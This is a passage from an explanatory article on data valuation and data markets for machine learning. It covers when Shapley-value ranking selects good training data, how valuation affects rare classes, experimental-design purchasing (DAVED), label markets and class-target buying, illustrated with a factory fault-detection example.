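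All these calculations assume that someone can train models on the sellers' data before the sale. *DataPerf* (2022), a set of benchmarks for work on data, describes actual purchasing as ad hoc, with buyers finding sellers, explaining what they need and estimating the data's usefulness themselves. In its purchasing benchmark, participants have a fixed budget and a set of evaluation examples, and they decide how many records to buy from each seller without seeing the data. The strategies it compared achieved widely different accuracies.

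### When ranking by Shapley value works

In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knows only the Shapley values of two datasets can't do better than a coin toss, in the worst case, at judging which would give the better model. They add two worst-case probabilities of a correct answer: one for when the first dataset is at least as good, and one for when the second is better. The sum can't exceed 1 under any decision rule, and a coin toss already gives 1.

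As their three-seller example showed, different markets can have the same Shapley values. In a market where datasets never overlap, the accuracy of any set could be the sum of its sellers' contributions, with 0.443 for P, 0.443 for Q and 0.073 for R. The Shapley values would be the same as in the factory's market. But P and Q together would score 0.887, while P and R would score 0.517, so buying P and Q would be correct here, though it was a mistake in the factory's market. Wang and colleagues show that leave-one-out and Banzhaf values have the same limitation.

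This is a worst case over every possible utility function, and ranking works perfectly under some conditions. Suppose a dataset contains k clean records and some bad ones, and replacing a bad record with a clean one never makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues prove that the k records with the highest Shapley values are then the best k to choose. This helps explain why Shapley values are good at finding wrong labels. The result doesn't help a buyer who can afford only some of the clean records. The condition can also fail when classes differ in size, because a slightly noisy record of a faulty machine may help more than the 451st clean record of a normal one.

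Ranking also works if each record has a fixed weight and a dataset's score always rises with the sum of its weights. The score can level off as data accumulates, but the order of the records' contributions must not depend on what the buyer already has. The factory case breaks this rule because Q adds more than R to an empty collection (0.90 against 0.10) but less once the buyer has P's data (0 against 0.06). Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a function of this form to the observed scores and using the quality of the fit to predict whether Shapley ranking will select well. In their experiments, the quality of the fit was strongly related to how well the ranking selected data.

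*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* explains how ranking records by value can select duplicates or records from a single class. Accuracy is an average over validation examples that need different training data, and a single total value for each record doesn't show which examples it helps with. The paper's method, NASH, calculates a record's Shapley value separately for each validation example. For each example, it adds up the values of the selected records and applies a function with diminishing returns, so further help with an example the model already gets right counts for little. It chooses records one at a time to raise the total across all examples.

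A simplified version with two classes instead of individual examples shows the effect. P's Shapley value is 0.497 for recall on normal machines and −0.037 for recall on faulty ones, and R's are −0.013 and 0.853. Suppose each class's total is capped at 0.5 and the classes are then weighted 0.9 and 0.1. P alone scores 0.443. Adding Q leaves the score almost unchanged, while adding R raises it to 0.485, so the buyer can choose R without recalculating the Shapley values.

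The theory assumes that every training record either always helps or always harms a given validation example, whatever other data is present. The paper finds few violations in practice.

Ranking data by ordinary Shapley value can still work very well. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), a buyer trained a model on noisy data, aiming for 69.6% accuracy. Random selection reached this target within 100 rounds only if the buyer took nearly all the data, while selection by Shapley value reached it with as little as 10%. However, to estimate the values, the buyer first had to collect noisy versions of every record for several rounds, including the records it didn't select.

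### What happens to a rare class

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested how selecting records by value changes the mix of classes. They used nine public tabular datasets on subjects including credit, diabetes and software defects, each with 417 to 1,600 training records. None had missing entries, so the researchers deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, then handled the gaps in twelve ways, from discarding incomplete rows to predicting the missing entries.

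They compared six valuation methods on nine datasets but ran only three on all nine: leave-one-out, truncated Monte Carlo Shapley and gradient Shapley, a faster estimate that replaces retraining with one training step per record. They ran CS-Shapley on five datasets, and Banzhaf and FairShap, which can value records by their effect on fairness between groups, on two each.

In one dataset of climate-model runs, 91.3% succeeded and the rest crashed. Both Shapley estimates gave the crashes lower values than the successes, while CS-Shapley, which scores a record mainly by its effect on its own class, gave the two classes similar values. As Naggita and LaChance removed the lowest-valued records, crashes became rarer under both Shapley estimates, but the class balance stayed fairly steady under CS-Shapley. Accuracy also fell at first when they removed low-valued records and rose when they removed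 high-valued ones, the reverse of what a buyer would expect. In the credit data, accuracy generally moved as expected.

Class balance here is the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest. The table shows how many of the nine datasets became less balanced when a fifth of the records were dropped. The ranges cover the different patterns of missing data and ways of handling it.

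| Method | Dropping the lowest-valued 20% | Dropping the highest-valued 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley | 7–9 | 4–5 |
| Gradient Shapley | 9 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 2–8 | 3–7 |

The results for the two Shapley estimates are consistent, but the tables don't include a comparison with random removal. Removing records at random would also worsen the balance in some datasets, and almost certainly in one where ten handwritten digits are equally common. The difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence of bias than the first column alone. The leave-one-out results could easily be due to chance.

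Data valuation can discard more records from some classes than others even when the classes are equally common. The digits 3, 4, 5 and 6 were no rarer than the others, but they made up a disproportionate share of the fifth of the records discarded using gradient Shapley, and accuracy fell. This bias may have come from how easily the model confuses the digits.

How missing data was handled also changed the values, even for records with no missing entries. In a survey about contraception, Naggita and LaChance compared deleting the incomplete column with a standard way of predicting its entries. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, so about a third of all pairs of records switched order. In the diabetes data, the leave-one-out rankings from different methods were usually negatively correlated. Sampling noise, which Semmler and de Benito Delgado found even when they repeated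 a calculation on identical data, may explain part of the change in the Shapley rankings, but not the change in the leave-one-out rankings, which involve no sampling.

Under-represented groups of people sometimes had lower values too, depending on the dataset and the group. In the contraception survey, people with many children often had low Monte Carlo Shapley values. In the credit data, dropping the records that had low values under either Shapley estimate reduced the ratio of women to men but did not make the age groups less balanced.

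These experiments show what a buyer would select by following the values. They involved no real sales, so they don't show whether real buyers do so. Naggita and LaChance propose publishing a short document, called a DValCard, with any set of values. The card records the data, the preparation steps, the valuation method and the effects of selecting by value. A buyer who sees from the card that a selection would discard most of the crashes could choose another method before spending any money.

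### Buying data for particular predictions

*DAVED* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a purchasing method for a buyer who has specific cases to predict, such as a patient's X-ray, and doesn't know the answers. The method chooses records that should make those particular predictions more accurate, without using data values. It comes from experimental design, the part of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take.

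They assume that the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of a record's features plus random noise. A pretrained network can supply the features when the data consists of images or text. If the buyer trains on a set of records, the expected squared error for a new case x is

noise variance × (1 + xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

where M is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the purchased records. The buyer can't reduce the noise, so the method minimises the average of xᵀ M⁻¹ x over the buyer's cases, subject to the total price staying within the budget.

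Suppose a buyer wants to predict a case with features (1, 1) and can buy two kinds of record, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). With n₁ records of the first kind and n₂ of the second, the quantity to minimise is 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. If the buyer has nine records of the first kind and one of the second, adding one of the first kind reduces this quantity by 0.011, while adding one of the second reduces it by 0.5, so the formula already accounts for redundancy.

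Under the formula, rare kinds of record also make up a larger share of the best purchase than of the buyer's cases. If 90% of the buyer's cases have features (1, 0) and 10% have features (0, 1), the quantity is 0.9/n₁ + 0.1/n₂ for n₁ records of the first kind and n₂ of the second. At equal prices, the best 100 records are 75 of the first kind and 25 of the second, because the best numbers are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. But if none of the buyer's cases resemble faulty machines, the formula gives no reason to buy records that do.

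Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so Lu and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Give every record for sale an equal weight.
2. For each record xⱼ, calculate the average of (xᵀ M⁻¹ xⱼ)² over the buyer's cases and divide it by the record's price. This measures how quickly the error would fall per unit of money.
3. Increase the weight of the record with the highest result and shrink all the others, choosing the size of the change that reduces the error most.
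4. Update M and repeat, typically for two to five times as many rounds as the number of records to buy.
5. Draw records at random according to their final weights until the budget runs out.

Sellers can do step 2 on their own computers, but they have to send the platform the features of each record it selects.

Lu and colleagues also criticise methods that choose records by their effect on a validation set, because the choice can overfit. They prove that, in the worst case, the extra error from choosing this way grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of validation examples. A buyer could do as well by training on the validation set alone. However, the proof applies to a buyer who finds the set of records that gives the lowest validation error, which isn't necessarily the set with the highest Shapley values.

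The experiments gave the validation-based methods 100 labelled examples and averaged the results over 100 buyers. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better. Data-OOB scores each record with models that did not train on it and needs no validation set.

| Data for sale | Random | Nearest-neighbour Shapley | Data-OOB | DAVED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1,000 records | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
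| Hospital stays, 1,000 | 301.0 | 175.7 | 169.7 | 206.7 |
| Hospital stays, 35,000 | 283.7 | 229.6 | 215.6 | 171.4 |
| Bone age from X-rays, 12,000 | 1,309 | 1,387 | 1,020 | 785 |
| Skin tone from photographs, 15,000 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Drug ratings from reviews, 3,500 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

DAVED did best in five of these six rows. For bone age, its error was equivalent to about 28 months, compared with 32 for Data-OOB and 36 for random selection. Nearest-neighbour Shapley did worse than random selection on three datasets. Ordinary Data Shapley was too slow for all but the two smallest datasets. It scored 0.87 on the artificial data and 294.9 on hospital stays, barely better than random selection.

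In a second test, Lu and colleagues varied the prices and gave cheaper records noisier labels. DAVED again had the lowest error on artificial data, hospital stays and bone age, but Data-OOB did better on drug ratings. A faster one-step version of DAVED did best on drug ratings and did well on skin tone. However, under one set of prices, its error on artificial data was 251.5, compared with 77.7 for random selection.

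These tasks all involve predicting a number, and DAVED has no targets for classes. It also does not use the sellers' labels when choosing data, so a seller whose labels were all wrong would be as likely to be chosen as an honest one with the same features. Its choices were less accurate when there were more cases to predict, and Lu and colleagues recommend between one and eight at a time. That range suits a doctor with a few X-rays better than a factory that wants a general fault detector.

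### Markets for labels

A factory may have years of sensor readings but no record of which machines later failed. In *How to Purchase Labels?*, Huang and Pinson (2025) design a market in which the buyer has the features and the sellers have the labels. They use active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples to label next.

One of their strategies chooses the record whose prediction is most uncertain by the formula xᵀ M⁻¹ x, as in DAVED. The other trains a committee of models on random samples of the labelled data and chooses the record on which they disagree most. The buyer adds a label to the model if

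improvement in the model ≥ asking price / amount the buyer would pay per unit of improvement

Huang and Pinson compare a pricing rule where the buyer pays the seller's asking price with one where the buyer pays the full amount the improvement is worth. In a test with house prices from Taiwan and artificial asking prices for the data, they aimed to reduce the uncertainty of the model's coefficients by 20% on a budget of £15.

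| Strategy | Labels bought | Cost at asking prices | Cost at the buyer's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 11 | £4.56 | £10.56 |
| Committee | 10 | £3.89 | £10.08 |
| Random | 20 | £10.08 | £9.98 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £7.96 | £10.31 |

At asking prices, active learning cost less than half as much as random buying. The costs in the last column are nearly equal because the buyer pays a fixed rate for improvement, so choosing better labels can't save money. Across 50 random splits of the data, the uncertainty strategy improved the model significantly more per label than random buying did, but the committee's advantage was not statistically significant.

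Choosing records by committee or uncertainty lost its advantage over buying at random when the task was to predict a building's energy use. With every label priced at £30, a budget of £1,200 bought 40 labels under any strategy. Random purchases reduced the error by 12.70%, compared with 11.39% for the committee and 11.12% for uncertainty. When the buyer paid for improvement instead, all three strategies reduced the error by about 17% for a little over £1,200. Buying a record the model is uncertain about doesn't always improve the forecast, particularly if the record is unusual for irrelevant reasons.

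The design also gives buyers and sellers reasons to misreport. The buyer sees each label before calculating the improvement, and under the second pricing rule it pays nothing for labels that don't help. It could therefore understate the improvement and keep the label without paying. Huang and Pinson argue that sellers can't gain by raising their asking prices, because a higher price makes a sale less likely. But under the first rule the buyer pays the asking price even for a label it doesn't use, so a seller with an uncertain record could charge more and still make the sale.

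The follow-up by Huang and Pinson (2026), in *QueryMarket*, removes the need to look at the label first. Records arrive one at a time, and the buyer must purchase each label immediately or lose it. The buyer considers only records that are more uncertain than most recent ones, and estimates the benefit of a label as

log(1 + xᵀ H⁻¹ x / λ)

where H plays the role of M but gives older data less weight, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If xᵀ H⁻¹ x is 0.1, λ is 0.99 and the buyer would pay £50 per unit of benefit, it pays at most £4.81. In a test on solar-power forecasts, the method had a better long-run balance of error and cost than the alternatives under both pricing rules.

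Buyers can't ask for a particular class in either market, because they learn the class only by buying the label. A buyer looking for faults could start with machines that the current model flags as possibly faulty, but would miss kinds of fault that were missing from its training data.

### Buying to a class target

When sellers advertise what their records contain, the buyer can set a target, although choosing the right one is harder. If the factory requires at least 100 faulty records, it buys R's data first, then P's, and reaches an accuracy of 0.96 for 550 without calculating any data values.

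*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes an algorithm that looks for the best class mix while the buyer is purchasing data. The buyer starts with a small batch, uses it to form several training sets with different class mixes, and checks which mix gives the best decision tree. The next batch moves the collection towards that mix, and the algorithm searches a narrower range of mixes as the money runs out. It limits each step so that the buyer doesn't pay for records that would have to be thrown away.

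Records from different classes may also differ in price. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022) divides a fixed budget between groups using a learning curve for each group, which shows how performance on that group improves with more data. For example, suppose the error on each class is proportional to 1 divided by its number of records, both classes matter equally, and a faulty record costs 4 while a normal one costs 1. With a budget of 900, the factory does best to buy 300 normal records and 150 faulty ones, spending two thirds of its money on the faulty records.

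A buyer often can't order a class directly, because each source supplies its own mix of classes. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) presents a method for planning purchases from such sources to match a target population. In a simulated classification task with a $500 budget, the method led to an error rate about 2 percentage points above that of the best possible linear classifier. With two simpler plans, one of which sampled uniformly, the gap was over 20 points.

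A target for each class can still produce a lopsided purchase. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) describes annotators marking structures such as ribs and vertebrae in images. Each of these categories looked under-represented by itself, so the selection method kept choosing them, and together they used over 80% of the annotation budget. The remedy was a cap on related categories as a group:

number of examples from a group in a batch ≤ maximum share × size of the batch

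Under this method, the buyer then spends the freed budget on the highest-scoring examples from other groups. A factory could have the same problem if it listed forty kinds of bearing fault but only one kind of motor fault.

Class targets don't protect a buyer against bad data. A seller could fill a quota by relabeling records of normal machines as faulty, or by sending 100 copies of one fault record. The buyer still needs to check whether the records improve recall for their labeled class.

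### Sellers of rare data over time

If buyers repeatedly selected data by values that favour common classes, sellers of rare data would make fewer sales. They might then stop collecting it, leaving less for later buyers. Each step is plausible, but only the first has direct experimental support. Naggita and LaChance showed that selecting by Shapley value can make classes less balanced in a single round. Neither their study nor the other selection studies tracked sellers.

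A small bias against rare classes could accumulate over time. Suppose 10% of the records offered are from a rare class, buyers reject the lowest-valued 20% of all records each year, and a rare record is 1.5 times as likely to be rejected as a common one. If sellers then supply the mix that buyers accepted the year before, the rare share falls to 8.9% after one year and 5.6% after five. The starting share and rejection rates are assumptions, and the result depends on sellers responding that quickly.

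Sellers' income can also affect which data is available to buy. In Fairshare's simulation, underpaid sellers left the market, which suggests how supply could shrink, but the simulation assumed they would leave and did not study rare classes. If R has high fixed costs and closes after losing a few sales, a buyer that later realises it needs records of faulty machines may have to wait years for new ones.

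Scarcity could also correct the problem. Once a buyer has plenty of normal records, each additional one adds little, so a buyer who recalculates will prefer R's data even when measuring value by plain accuracy. Some buyers, such as micro1, already offer more for unusual data. But the correction works only if the buyer notices what is missing. If the factory draws next year's validation set from this year's purchases, and those contain no faulty machines, a model that labels everything normal will score 100%.
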